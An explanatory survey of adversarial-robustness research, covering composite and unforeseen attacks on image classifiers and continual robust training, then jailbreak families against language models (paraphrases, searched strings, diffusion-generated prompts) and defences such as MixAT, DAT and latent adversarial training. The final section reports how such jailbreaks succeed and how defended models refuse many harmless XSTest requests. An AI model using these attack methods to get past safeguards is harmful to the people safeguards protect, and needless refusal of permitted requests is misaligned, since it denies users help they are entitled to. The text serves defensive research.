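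Each semantic perturbation has a single number that sets its strength, such as the angle of rotation. The attack adjusts that number with component-wise PGD:

$$\delta_k^{(t+1)} = \operatorname{clip}_k\big(\delta_k^{(t)} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_{\delta_k} L)\big),$$

where δₖ is the strength of change k, α is the step size, and the clip keeps δₖ within its allowed range. With the published settings, the attack turns the image by 2.5 degrees per step for ten steps and never goes beyond 10 degrees. It finishes one kind of change before starting the next. Adjusting all the strengths at once made the attack weaker, probably because the search then has more variables.

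The order of the changes matters. For a pixel with a value of 0.4, multiplying by 1.3 for contrast and then adding 0.2 for brightness gives 0.72, while adding first gives 0.78. Six changes have 720 possible orders, too many to try on every image.

To search more efficiently, Hsiung and colleagues use a table of weights, with one row for each position in the sequence and one column for each kind of change. The weights in each row and column add up to 1. At each position, the attack uses that row's weights to blend the images that the changes would produce. If the first row gives 0.7 to hue and 0.3 to rotation, the first blend is 70% the hue-shifted image and 30% the rotated one. Blending makes the loss a smooth function of the weights, so the attack can follow the gradient to better weights. The attack then rescales the rows and columns and converts the table into a definite order with the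 Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for matching items to positions. It repeats this process up to five times, stopping once the model misclassifies the image.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 trained only against L-infinity attacks kept 10.8% accuracy when all six changes were applied in random order, and 3.7% when the attack searched for the most damaging order. Tests on ImageNet with pairs of changes suggest that attacks usually work best when noise is added last. Changing the contrast and then adding noise made an L-infinity-trained model misclassify 58.2% of the images it had originally classified correctly, compared with 48.8% in the reverse order. This is probably because the attack fits the noise to a particular image, and changing the image afterward makes the noise less effective.

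### Training on composite attacks

Hsiung and colleagues' defence, generalised adversarial training (GAT), uses the composite attack as the inner maximization of adversarial training. It fine-tunes an L-infinity-robust model because training from scratch was unstable. On CIFAR-10, they trained one version with random attack orders and another with searched orders. The table gives accuracies for ResNet-50 models in percent. The L-infinity figures were measured with AutoAttack, and the attacks in the last two columns use searched orders.

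| Data and training | Clean | L-infinity | Five semantic changes | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.2 | 0.0 | 44.2 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 87.0 | 49.2 | 21.3 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10, GAT, random order | 82.3 | 38.7 | 66.0 | 18.8 |
| CIFAR-10, GAT, searched order | 82.1 | 41.9 | 66.6 | 21.8 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.1 | 0.0 | 20.6 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 62.4 | 28.9 | 9.0 | 2.8 |
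| ImageNet, GAT, random order | 60.0 | 20.9 | 38.9 | 11.8 |

On both datasets, models are less robust to combined semantic changes after L-infinity training than after ordinary training. GAT greatly improves robustness to these changes but lowers L-infinity accuracy by seven to eleven points. Adding noise to the semantic changes still cuts GAT's ImageNet accuracy from 38.9% to 11.8%.

The combined attack is stronger than a union of the same attacks, in which each is tried separately and any success counts. Against the L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 model, the attacks on hue, saturation, rotation, brightness and contrast defeated 19.3%, 2.6%, 9.3%, 11.7% and 8.4% of the correctly classified images. Their union could therefore defeat at most the sum, 51.3%, but the combined attack defeated 75.5%. The gap is much smaller for the GAT model trained with searched orders, where the sum is 14.9% and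 the combined attack defeated 18.8%.

Training on random semantic changes isn't enough to get these results. Hsiung and colleagues applied random changes in random orders to CIFAR-10 images, then used those images for ordinary L-infinity adversarial training, starting from an L-infinity-robust WideResNet-34. The model kept 47.5% accuracy against the five semantic changes and 9.8% against all six. GAT with searched orders reached 66.7% and 21.9% on the same kind of network.

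GAT needs a lot of computation. On CIFAR-10, training a ResNet-50 on eight GPUs took about 16 hours with random orders and 28 hours with searched orders. The ImageNet model took about three days on 64 GPUs, and Hsiung and colleagues used only random orders for it to save time.

### Are global changes too weak a test?

Hsiung and colleagues also built CARBEN, a benchmark for combinations of L-infinity noise with rotations and colour shifts. Dai and colleagues question how well it reflects robustness to multiple attacks. CARBEN's rotations and hue shifts apply one setting to the whole image, and Dai and colleagues consider them weaker than StAdv and ReColor, which optimise over individual pixels. Pin-Yu Chen of IBM Research co-wrote both the GAT paper and the paper by Dai and colleagues.

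Hsiung and colleagues' results partly support the objection. Changing only the saturation makes each CIFAR-10 model they tested misclassify under 5% of the images it had classified correctly. A model could also learn to ignore a uniform colour shift without becoming robust to one that varies from pixel to pixel. A high CARBEN score therefore wouldn't show that a model resists StAdv or ReColor. A low score is still informative, because stronger attacks could only lower it. Even the best GAT model is only 21.9% accurate on CIFAR-10 when these weak changes are combined with noise.

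The same paper argues less convincingly that standard L-infinity tests rank models misleadingly. Hsiung and colleagues compared the ranking of ten leading RobustBench models under AutoAttack with their ranking under composite attacks. The rank correlation was 0.36 when the composite attacks used random orders and 0.38 when they searched for an order, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But the two composite rankings had a correlation of only 0.16 with each other. The ten models may be too similar for any of these rankings to be reliable.

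### Combinations in natural and physical settings

Some newer work considers combinations that arise without an attacker, such as bad weather together with poor camera contrast. Real images with several such problems are hard to collect, so *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) generates training images by chaining together learned models that each reproduce one kind of natural change. In a test with simultaneous shifts in brightness and contrast, classifiers trained this way were nearly 25% more robust than the baselines.

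*PBCAT* (2025) applies composite adversarial training to object detectors, which locate and name the objects in an image. It uses patch-based training to defend against attacks that someone could carry out on physical objects. Most adversarial training has instead dealt with L-infinity noise over the whole image, which researchers generally consider infeasible to apply in the physical world.

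## What happens when a new attack type appears?

Composite attacks combine perturbation types that the defender already knows, but researchers also keep inventing new types. A defender can train a model to resist attacks that were not used in training, or update the model quickly once a new attack becomes known. Tests of the first approach must exclude the new attack from training. Tests of the second must also measure how long the update takes and how much robustness to older attacks the model loses.

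### Eight attacks outside the training set

Croce and Hein tested their CIFAR-10 models on eight attack types that none of the models had trained on. In the three sparse attacks, the attacker changes a few pixels, pastes in a patch or alters a frame around the border. The other five are the adversarial fog, snow, Gabor noise, elastic and JPEG attacks from Kang and colleagues. The table gives accuracies in percent and shows four of the eight attacks separately.

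| Trained against | Clean | Few pixels | Snow | Fog | JPEG | Average of eight | Union of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.4 | 0.1 | 3.9 | 47.3 | 0.0 | 12.2 | 0.0 |
| L-infinity | 81.9 | 7.3 | 35.9 | 36.0 | 5.1 | 30.5 | 2.0 |
| L2 | 87.8 | 13.2 | 22.1 | 44.9 | 14.0 | 29.6 | 4.5 |
| L1 | 83.5 | 40.9 | 20.6 | 35.6 | 25.5 | 34.9 | 8.6 |
| Perceptual distance | 82.6 | 23.3 | 25.6 | 53.5 | 13.7 | 33.9 | 8.0 |
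| Three norms (MAX) | 80.1 | 35.1 | 35.0 | 34.5 | 33.5 | 39.7 | 15.3 |
| L1 and L-infinity (E-AT) | 79.1 | 39.5 | 33.4 | 34.8 | 38.7 | 40.4 | 15.9 |

MAX and E-AT have almost twice the union accuracy of the best specialist. The other multi-norm methods, SAT (13.8%), MSD (12.9%) and AVG (10.9%), also beat it. E-AT is nearly as accurate as the L1 specialist on few-pixel attacks and the L-infinity specialist on snow, so no single attack reduces its accuracy as far as JPEG reduces the L-infinity specialist's.

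Some of these attacks are not entirely new. A four-pixel attack always lies inside the L1 ball of radius 12, because each pixel has three values and each value can change by at most 1. The JPEG result is better evidence that multi-norm training carries over to new attack types, since E-AT beats all three specialists there by at least 13 points.

The benefit is limited, since at least one of the eight attacks still succeeds on five images in six. Against fog, the multi-norm models do worse than a model with no adversarial training. They also gain nothing on ordinary corruptions such as random noise and blur, where E-AT scores 71.3%, the undefended model 71.6% and the L2 specialist 79.2%.

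### Perceptual adversarial training

The perceptual model in the table comes from Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2021), who designed their method for unforeseen attacks. Their training attack limits LPIPS, the perceptual distance that MultiRobustBench also uses, rather than a norm. If the allowed set contains every change that people would barely notice, a model that resists the whole set should also resist attacks not yet invented.

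Whether this is a fair test of unforeseen attacks depends on how much the attacks' perturbation sets overlap. According to *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022), the LPIPS attack was the strongest in the original tests and its perturbation set contained a large part of the other attacks' sets, so the model had in effect trained on a harder version of the test. In Croce and Hein's comparison, the model's union accuracy was half that of E-AT, but it was a ResNet-50 and the other models were WideResNet-28-10s, so the training method isn't the only difference.

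The method is also very sensitive to the LPIPS radius. With a radius of 0.5, a ResNet-50 classified 86.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly but had a union accuracy of only 2.1% over L-infinity noise, L2 noise of radius 1, StAdv's pixel shifts and ReColor's colour changes. Raising the LPIPS radius to 1 increased union accuracy to 27.8% but reduced clean accuracy to 71.6%.

### Variation regularisation

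Dai and colleagues asked when training on a smaller set of perturbations protects against a larger one. They call the perturbations used in training the source, S, and those available to the attacker the target, T. If T lies inside S, the training loss already covers the attack. They call an attacker unforeseen if T contains all of S and more.

Suppose the model consists of a feature extractor h followed by a classifier. The variation of h over a set of changes N is the average, over images, of the largest distance between the features of two altered copies:

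$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2\Big].$$

The most damaging copy in S also belongs to T, so its features can't be farther from those of the most damaging copy in T than the largest distance between any two copies in T. If the classifier stretches distances by a factor of at most σ, and the loss changes by at most ρ times the change in the classifier's output, then

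$$L_T - L_S \le \rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T),$$

where L_T and L_S are the expected losses under the worst changes in each set.

The trainer can't compute V(h,T) without knowing T. Dai and colleagues therefore assume that there is an increasing function s, called an expansion function, with s(0) = 0 and V(h,T) ≤ s(V(h,S)) for every model h in the family under study. Lowering the variation over the source S then also lowers the bound on the variation over the target T.

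This assumption can fail. For example, if the source contains only the unaltered image, every model has zero variation over it, even if its features vary widely under other perturbations. For linear feature extractors and Lp balls, Dai and colleagues prove that a linear expansion function exists if there is an upper limit on the ratio between the most and the least a feature extractor can stretch its inputs. But the function may be steep. A feature that copies one pixel value can vary about 16 times as much under L2 changes of radius 0.5 as under L-infinity changes of radius 8/255.

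For neural networks, the evidence is only empirical. Dai and colleagues measured source and target variation in 315 saved ResNet-18 models for each source norm. A line with a fairly small slope lay above all the resulting points. Those tests covered L2 and L-infinity changes, so they don't show that a similar line exists for an untried kind of attack.

The training method, variation regularisation, adds the source variation to the usual adversarial loss:

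$$\min_f\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x_i)} L(f(x'),y_i)+\lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x_i)}\|h(x')-h(x'')\|_2\Big].$$

The second term needs its own attack, which perturbs two copies of the image at once to push their features apart. In the main experiments, h is the whole network, so the features are the logits, the class scores it outputs before converting them to probabilities.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 in percent. The last column covers the source attack, L-infinity noise of radius 12/255, L2 noise of radius 1, StAdv and ReColor.

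| Network and source | λ | Clean | Source | Source and StAdv | Union of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, L2 | 0 | 88.5 | 66.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| ResNet-18, L2 | 1 | 85.2 | 67.4 | 34.4 | 11.8 |
| ResNet-18, L-infinity | 0 | 82.8 | 47.5 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| ResNet-18, L-infinity | 0.5 | 72.9 | 48.8 | 18.6 | 12.6 |
| WideResNet-28-10, L-infinity | 0 | 85.9 | 49.9 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| WideResNet-28-10, L-infinity | 0.7 | 72.7 | 49.9 | 25.3 | 14.7 |

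The models remain robust to the source attack, and union accuracy rises by 10 to 14 points, largely because they resist StAdv better. Clean accuracy falls by three points for the L2 source and by ten or more for L-infinity. On CIFAR-100 with an L-infinity source, the penalty lowered clean accuracy by six points and raised union accuracy by one.

A drop in accuracy like this is unsurprising, because the bound limits only the gap between two losses. A model that gives every image the same scores has no variation and no gap, but it's useless. Dai and colleagues suspect that the penalty makes the decision boundary too smooth to fit some images. They also warn that the bound can be too loose to predict how a model will do against an unforeseen attack.

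Adding the penalty to perceptual training helped most at the small LPIPS radius. Union accuracy rose from 2.1% to 24.9%, while clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points and accuracy against L-infinity noise fell by 7.4 points. At the larger radius, union accuracy rose only from 27.8% to 28.8%. The 27.8% came from the original perceptual-training paper, so this small gain may reflect differences in testing rather than the penalty.

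### Tolerances and a deadline

A deployed model doesn't have to face every future attack unchanged. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, studied a defender who learns of new attacks one at a time and can update the model after each. Their goal, continual adaptive robustness, comes from a 2024 position paper and has three settings:

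- δ_known, the highest acceptable loss when the defender has had time to respond to every known attack
- δ_unknown, a higher limit that applies just after a new attack appears
- Δt, the time allowed for the update

The loss is always the union loss over all attacks known so far. Suppose a company measures loss as the error rate and chooses limits of 50% and 80% and a deadline of one day. If someone publishes a new image-warping attack at noon on Monday, the model must from that moment classify at least 20% of images correctly under every attack, old and new. By noon on Tuesday, it must classify at least 50% correctly.

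Retraining from scratch on the longer list of attacks would probably meet the loss limits but miss a short deadline. Keeping one model built for unforeseen attacks would meet any deadline, but it would meet the loss limits only if δ_known were very generous. Continual robust training is a compromise in which the defender trains a model against the first attack, then fine-tunes it briefly whenever another appears.

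The definition leaves out attacks that the defender hasn't discovered. If an attacker keeps a new method secret, the period for responding to it never begins. Dai and colleagues say that a real system would also need monitoring to detect such attacks and reproduce them for training.

### Why logit distance limits the gap

The method's central idea follows from a short calculation for a single image x. Let a₁ and a₂ be the versions of x that two attacks produce, and let h now stand for the whole network, so that h(x) is the list of logits. If the loss changes by at most M times the distance that the logits move, then

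$$L(h(a_1),y)-L(h(a_2),y)\le M\,\|h(a_1)-h(a_2)\|_2.$$

The route from h(a₁) to h(a₂) by way of the clean logits h(x) can't be shorter than the direct one. Writing Dⱼ(x) for the farthest that attack j can move the logits from h(x), this gives

$$L(h(a_1),y)-L(h(a_2),y)\le M\big(D_1(x)+D_2(x)\big).$$

Averaging over images gives the theorem except for its sampling-error term, which shrinks as the number of images grows. (The published term should be twice as large, because the difference between two losses has twice the range of a single loss.) The same argument limits how far the union loss can rise above the clean loss.

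For example, a network might give a frog picture logits of 4 for frog, 1 for deer and 0 for bird. One attack changes them to (2, 2, 0), a distance of 2.24, and another to (3, 1, 1), a distance of 1.41. The cross-entropy losses are 0.76 and 0.24, so the gap is 0.52. With M = √2, which is valid for cross-entropy, the bound is 5.2 even if neither attack can move the logits any farther. That is about ten times the actual gap, so the bound is more useful as a guide to what to penalise than as a guarantee.

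Dai and colleagues therefore add a penalty on D, which they call adversarial L2 regularisation:

$$R=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m D(x_i),$$

where m is the number of training images and D(xᵢ) is the farthest that the current training attack can move the logits of image xᵢ. This is close to variation regularisation, but it measures distances from the clean image and so has to search for only one altered copy. Its value is always between half the variation and the full variation. The new theorem also doesn't require one attack's set to contain the other's.

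The theorem limits forgetting as long as the penalty keeps both distances small. If the fine-tuned model has a low loss on the new attack, its loss on the old one can't be much higher. The theorem is less informative about unforeseen attacks, because during initial training the defender doesn't know the second attack and can penalise only D₁. D₂ may or may not shrink too, so the argument still relies on an assumption much like the expansion function.

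The theorem also requires a bounded, continuous loss. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, and the error rate jumps when the predicted class changes, so neither qualifies without modification. Finally, the theorem compares two attacks on one fixed model. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't compare the model before and after fine-tuning.

During 25 epochs of fine-tuning on StAdv, the distance that attacks moved the logits rose and fell together with the gap between union loss and clean loss, and both were lower with the penalty. The clean loss fell in either case, but the union loss fell with the penalty and rose without it.

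### Four attacks in sequence

In the main experiment, Dai and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs against L2 attacks. They then added StAdv, L-infinity and ReColor attacks, in that order, and fine-tuned the model for ten epochs after each addition. They compared training on only the newest attack, using MAX over all known attacks, and using E-AT's rule, which selects one known attack per batch, picking high-loss attacks more often. The table shows union accuracy over the attacks known at each stage, in percent.

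| Fine-tuning | L2 | + StAdv | + L-infinity | + ReColor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 69.7 | 41.1 | 8.0 | 2.5 |
| Newest attack only, with penalty | 69.8 | 55.0 | 36.7 | 19.2 |
| E-AT's rule | 69.7 | 48.1 | 29.0 | 29.4 |
| E-AT's rule, with penalty | 69.8 | 55.8 | 35.7 | 34.9 |
| MAX | 69.7 | 51.3 | 35.2 | 36.0 |

Training on only the newest attack makes a model less robust to earlier ones. Updating on StAdv reduced L2 accuracy from 69.7% to 45.5%, and then updating on L-infinity reduced StAdv accuracy from 54.5% to 11.2%. With the penalty, these drops were smaller, from 69.8% to 62.2% and from 61.5% to 47.3%. But the penalty alone was not enough by the last stage, when only the methods that continued training on old attacks kept accuracy near 30% or above.

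The penalty had its largest effect before any new attack was introduced. After initial training without it, the model had 2.1% accuracy against StAdv and a union accuracy of 1.2% over all four attacks. With it, the figures were 48.2% and 31.3%, and clean accuracy was only 1.7 points lower. Three rounds of fine-tuning with E-AT's rule then added less than four points to the union accuracy. Dai and colleagues used AutoAttack for the norm-bounded attacks but only 20 gradient steps for StAdv and ReColor, so gradient masking could account for part of the penalty's large gain, which should be tested against stronger attacks.

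An update can also leave a model more vulnerable to the next attack. After the StAdv update with E-AT's rule and the penalty, accuracy against the L-infinity attack, which arrived next, dropped from 34.0% to 15.4%, and union accuracy over all four attacks fell by half, to 15.3%. Until the following update, the original model would have protected a defender better.

### Training time

A MAX update took 4.0 hours after the first new attack and 8.5 hours at the end of the sequence. Updates with E-AT's rule took about as long at the end as they had after the first new attack. The last one took 3.4 hours with the penalty and 2.3 hours without it.

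The penalised sequence took 26.9 hours, including initial training. Training from scratch on all four attacks with MAX took 61.1 hours and reached a union accuracy of 37.4%. Training from scratch with one randomly chosen attack per batch took 13.2 hours and reached 30.8%. Continual training therefore doesn't save time for a defender who already knows all four attacks and is content with random choice. It does save time when attacks appear separately, because each update takes a few hours instead of thirteen or more.

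The timings are approximate. The paper's appendix lists 11.2 hours instead of 17.2 for initial training with the penalty, although the accuracies are identical. Times for training from scratch count only the epochs up to the best one, which makes those methods look a little faster than they are in practice.

### Different orders and datasets

Dai and colleagues repeated the experiment starting with L-infinity, followed by StAdv, ReColor and L2. They also used CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Here is the final union accuracy over all four attack types, in percent, after ten epochs of fine-tuning per attack.

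| Data and first attack | E-AT's rule | E-AT's rule, with penalty | MAX fine-tuning | MAX from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 29.4 | 34.9 | 36.0 | 37.4 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 37.2 | 38.2 | 41.5 | 37.4 |
| ImageNette, L2 | 36.3 | 42.6 | 41.4 | 55.3 |
| ImageNette, L-infinity | 50.6 | 52.0 | 54.2 | 55.3 |
| CIFAR-100, L2 | 10.6 | 8.1 | 14.6 | 18.7 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | 15.8 | 16.0 | 18.6 | 19.2 |

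Starting with L-infinity gave better results on every dataset and with every fine-tuning method, by up to 14 points. The penalty helped most when training did not start with L-infinity, except on CIFAR-100, where it lowered union accuracy by 2.5 points. Dai and colleagues think CIFAR-100 may be too hard, since even clean accuracy there is only 60% to 70%.

MAX without the penalty did better than E-AT's rule with the penalty in five of the six rows. A defender who can wait eight hours rather than three for an update on CIFAR-10 should probably use MAX. The experiments don't include MAX fine-tuning with the penalty, the obvious combination to try.

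Fine-tuning a model on a new attack can make it less robust overall. In the CIFAR-10 sequence that began with L-infinity, the penalised model had 60.4% accuracy against L2 attacks before it trained on them, and 40.7% union accuracy over all four attack types. The L2 update barely changed L2 accuracy but lowered union accuracy to 38.2%. Testing the current model on a new attack before fine-tuning could avoid such a loss.

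### Where the penalty helps

The penalty can be applied during initial training, fine-tuning or both, and Dai and colleagues tested each stage separately. For initial training, they tested CIFAR-10 models against twelve attack types, including snow, elastic warping and a kaleidoscope pattern. They also tried a penalty that takes less computation, which adds random uniform noise to the image and measures how far the logits move, without running an attack.

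These are the results, in percent, for models trained against L-infinity attacks.

| Penalty in initial training | Clean | L-infinity | Average of twelve | Union of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5 | 51.0 | 48.7 | 1.3 |
| Adversarial L2 | 83.2 | 51.5 | 50.0 | 5.5 |
| Uniform noise | 78.0 | 40.6 | 51.6 | 8.4 |

The noise penalty gave the highest average and union accuracy but lowered accuracy by ten points against the attack the model had trained on. Its union accuracy was still only 8.4%, so more than nine in ten images were misclassified under at least one of the twelve attacks.

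Dai and colleagues tested fine-tuning on ImageNette with all 144 pairs of a first and a second attack, starting from models trained without a penalty. The adversarial penalty raised union accuracy for most pairs (by 8.7 points when StAdv came first and the kaleidoscope attack second), but it lowered clean accuracy. The noise penalty reduced union accuracy for many pairs, so it is useful only in initial training.

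### Later work on continual defence

Continual learning, which studies how models can learn one task after another without forgetting, offers other remedies. *SHIELD* (2025) combines it with adversarial robustness, and criticises defences that adapt at test time because they handle new attacks but neglect earlier ones. *Learning to Verify* (2026) is mainly about detecting adversarial inputs, but cites continual robust training as a way to keep up with attackers without repeatedly rebuilding the model.

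*Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (2025) keeps specialised experts and selects routers to combine what they have learned. It reports the best results so far on several attack sequences on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and high clean accuracy. Separate experts should make forgetting easier to avoid, but an attacker can target the routing as well as the classification, as Zhang and Wang's joint attack on Robust CurveMoE did.

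## What does this work imply for defending language models against jailbreaks?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce harmful output its developer trained it to withhold. Researchers group jailbreaks into families by how the attacker builds the prompt. One family rewords the request, another translates it, and another adds a string of characters found by automated search. A model can resist one family and fail against another, much as an image classifier trained against L-infinity noise fails against L1 attacks.

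| Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|
| Perturbation type | Jailbreak family |
| Specialist | Model trained against one family |
| Union accuracy | Share of harmful requests the model refuses under every family |
| Clean accuracy | Helpfulness on ordinary requests, with few needless refusals |

*MixAT* (2025) describes adversarial training of language models with the same min-max formula that Mądry and colleagues used for images. The set of allowed changes can be an Lp ball, all rephrasings of a prompt or all added strings. The paper also counts a harmful request as broken if at least one attack succeeds, so the share of broken requests is one minus union accuracy. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues make a looser comparison. They worry that jailbreak defence could repeat the experience of computer vision, where existing attacks often defeated new defences.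 The idea that specific findings about norms, such as the drawbacks of joint training, also apply to text is an inference, though.

### Where the comparison fails

We can reasonably assume that an image keeps its label when altered within a small Lp radius, but there is no equivalent radius for a rewritten prompt. Some training methods use an L2 ball around the prompt's embeddings, the vectors that represent it inside the model, but most points in that ball correspond to no text. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) sets the radius to infinity and limits the attack only by its number of steps. Certificates for norm balls and the geometric argument behind E-AT therefore have no direct counterpart for prompts.

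The goal is different too. Hu and colleagues point out that a language model must avoid harmful output whatever the prompt, even if rewriting has changed the prompt's meaning.

A language model that refuses every request withstands every jailbreak family, so resisting one family can't be incompatible with resisting another, unlike the perturbation types in Tramèr and Boneh's toy task. The trade-off is instead between resisting more families and answering harmless requests. A language model's union score therefore means little without a measure of how often the model refuses harmless requests.

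Unlike test images, which come with labels, a language model's answers have to be judged harmful or harmless, usually by another language model. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, checked some of their judge's verdicts by hand. They estimated that, in some cases, most of the attacks it had marked as successful might have failed. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models and found that their ranking depended on how it measured success.

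Repeated attempts also matter because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *MixAT* sampled ten answers per prompt at several settings of temperature, which controls how random the answers are. As temperature increased, the average attack success rate barely changed, but the chance that at least one of the ten answers was harmful rose.

Defenders also cannot list all the attack families in advance. *DoubtProbe* (2026) notes that even within a family, prompts vary so much that a detector trained on a limited set of attacks has difficulty covering them.

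Defenders of language models have one advantage over defenders of image classifiers because a separate filter can read both the prompt and the answer and block the exchange. An image classifier outputs only a label, such as "frog", so a filter has little to inspect.

### Mixing paraphrases with continuous attacks

The closest language-model experiment to multi-norm training combines paraphrases with continuous changes to the embeddings. Let R(x) be the set of rephrasings of a request x, and B₂(x, ε) the L2 ball around its embeddings. *MixAT* compares two ways of combining them:

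$$N_{\text{DualAT}}(x) = R(x) \cup B_2(x,\epsilon), \qquad N_{\text{MixAT}}(x) = R(x) + B_2(0,\epsilon).$$

DualAT picks one kind of attack for each batch, as SAT does with norms. MixAT adds the continuous change to a paraphrase, like a composite attack on an image, but in about half of its batches it applies the change to the original request instead. Both methods train the model to make harmful answers less likely and refusals more likely, with an extra term to preserve its ordinary behaviour.

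The table gives results for Zephyr-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. Every column except the last shows the percentage of 40 harmful requests for which an attack succeeded. In the "any" column, this is the percentage for which at least one of seven tests succeeded, including sending the request unaltered. The last column shows the percentage of requests the model answered in XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests designed to expose needless refusals.

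| Trained on | Paraphrases | Prompts refined by a model | Searched strings | Human-written jailbreaks | Any | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.5 | 97.5 | 85.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| Searched strings | 65.0 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 45.0 | 77.5 | 33.6 |
| Paraphrases | 2.5 | 15.0 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| Continuous changes | 25.0 | 55.0 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 67.5 | 50.0 |
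| DualAT | 2.5 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 47.2 |
| MixAT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 74.0 |
| MixAT and searched strings | 0.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 56.4 |

Language models trained against one kind of attack behave much like image models trained that way. The model trained on strings found by search resists all such strings but fails against 65% of paraphrase attacks, and the model trained on paraphrases shows roughly the reverse. For each model, at least one attack succeeds on 77.5% of requests. Training on two kinds of attack together lowers that figure far more than training on either alone.

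MixAT's advantage over DualAT is less certain. The two differ by only three requests out of 40 on Zephyr-7B, although MixAT also led on Llama3-8B, with 25.0% against DualAT's 37.5%. On images, by contrast, Rowe and colleagues' model trained only on composite attacks had lower union accuracy than their MAX model.

MixAT also protects against some types of attack not included in its training. No prompt refined by another model succeeded against Zephyr-7B, though the training included no such prompts. Attack strings found by search remained the weak point until the training included some of them, which increased training time from about two hours to sixteen on the same GPU.

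Training against one family of attacks can make a model more vulnerable to another. On Qwen2.5-32B, paraphrase training reduced the success rate of paraphrase attacks from 60.0% to 35.0%. But it raised the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated method of refining prompts, from 17.5% to 55.0% (from 7 to 22 of 40 requests), and that of searched strings from 70.0% to 80.0%. MixAT reduced all of these rates to 7.5% or less on the same model, so the increases came from training only on paraphrases.

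Training with MixAT makes models refuse far more requests. After this training, Llama3-8B answered only 40.0% of the XSTest requests and Qwen2.5-32B answered 47.2%, while the undefended models answered 98% or more. XSTest is deliberately hard, so the trained models would refuse a smaller share of ordinary requests. Their scores on general knowledge fell by less than two points.

### One new family in the test

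Hu and colleagues tested the version of MixAT that also trains on strings found by search, and they added a newer attack that uses a diffusion language model to write natural-sounding prompts to match a harmful answer. The new attack succeeded on 77% of requests for Llama3-8B and 75% for Qwen2.5-14B, while none of the other four attacks succeeded on more than 5% for either model.

*MixAT* had reported rates of 15% and 5% for any attack on those two models. It used different requests and judges, but one new attack family accounts for nearly all of the increase.

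Hu and colleagues' own method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), starts from harmful answers and uses the diffusion model to generate 1,000 prompts for each. DAT keeps the 16 prompts that work best and trains against continuous changes to them. These results are percentages for Llama3-8B, and the "any" column covers five attacks on 100 requests.

| Trained on | Searched strings | Random variations | Diffusion prompts | Any | XSTest score |
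|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 39 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Continuous changes | 4 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Diffusion prompts | 20 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| Both (DAT) | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

DAT is nine points worse than the diffusion specialist against diffusion prompts, a loss like the one joint training causes on images. But it cuts the "any" rate from 88% to 36%. On Qwen2.5-14B, the "any" rate is 18%, and the XSTest score falls from 74.8% without a defence to 46.4%.

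The comparison with MixAT favours DAT because DAT's training prompts are generated by the same method as the attack that decides the result. The harmful requests used in training and testing come from different benchmarks, so the model hasn't simply memorised them. The result shows that training on one family of attacks protects against new examples from that family, but it doesn't show that DAT would resist a different family.

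The theory behind DAT replaces the radius with a distance between distributions. Hu and colleagues prove that if the loss never exceeds M, and the generated prompts differ from naturally occurring ones by an average total variation distance of at most ε, then the expected losses under the two distributions differ by at most 2Mε. With M = 1 and ε = 0.1, the difference is at most 0.2. This guarantee covers only the average loss, so an attacker can still look for rare prompts that hardly affect it.

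### Changing the model's hidden activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) attacks a model's activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its answer. Sheshadri and colleagues used PGD to find L2-limited changes to the activations at four layers, chosen to make a harmful answer more likely, and trained the model to refuse despite those changes. They hoped that attacks on the model's more abstract internal features would represent many kinds of jailbreak.

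On Llama3-8B, their combination of LAT with continuous changes to the embeddings held the success rates of six attacks to at most 6.8%, compared with a high of 48.8% against the undefended model. Ordinary refusal training had raised the success rate of prompts refined by another model from 8.9% to 14.3%, but with LAT it was 3.3%. The model trained with LAT still answered 99.8% of harmless requests written in the style of the harmful ones. On Llama2-7B, training on attack strings found by search needed over 700 times as many forward and backward passes as LAT.

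The six success rates add up to about 11%, so if they are shares of the same requests, at least one attack could have succeeded on no more than about 11% of them. The model looked weaker when *MixAT* later tested a released LAT version of Llama3-8B. At least one of seven tests jailbroke it on 40.0% of requests, and it answered only 63.6% of XSTest. The success rates aren't directly comparable because the two papers used different requests, judges and attacks.

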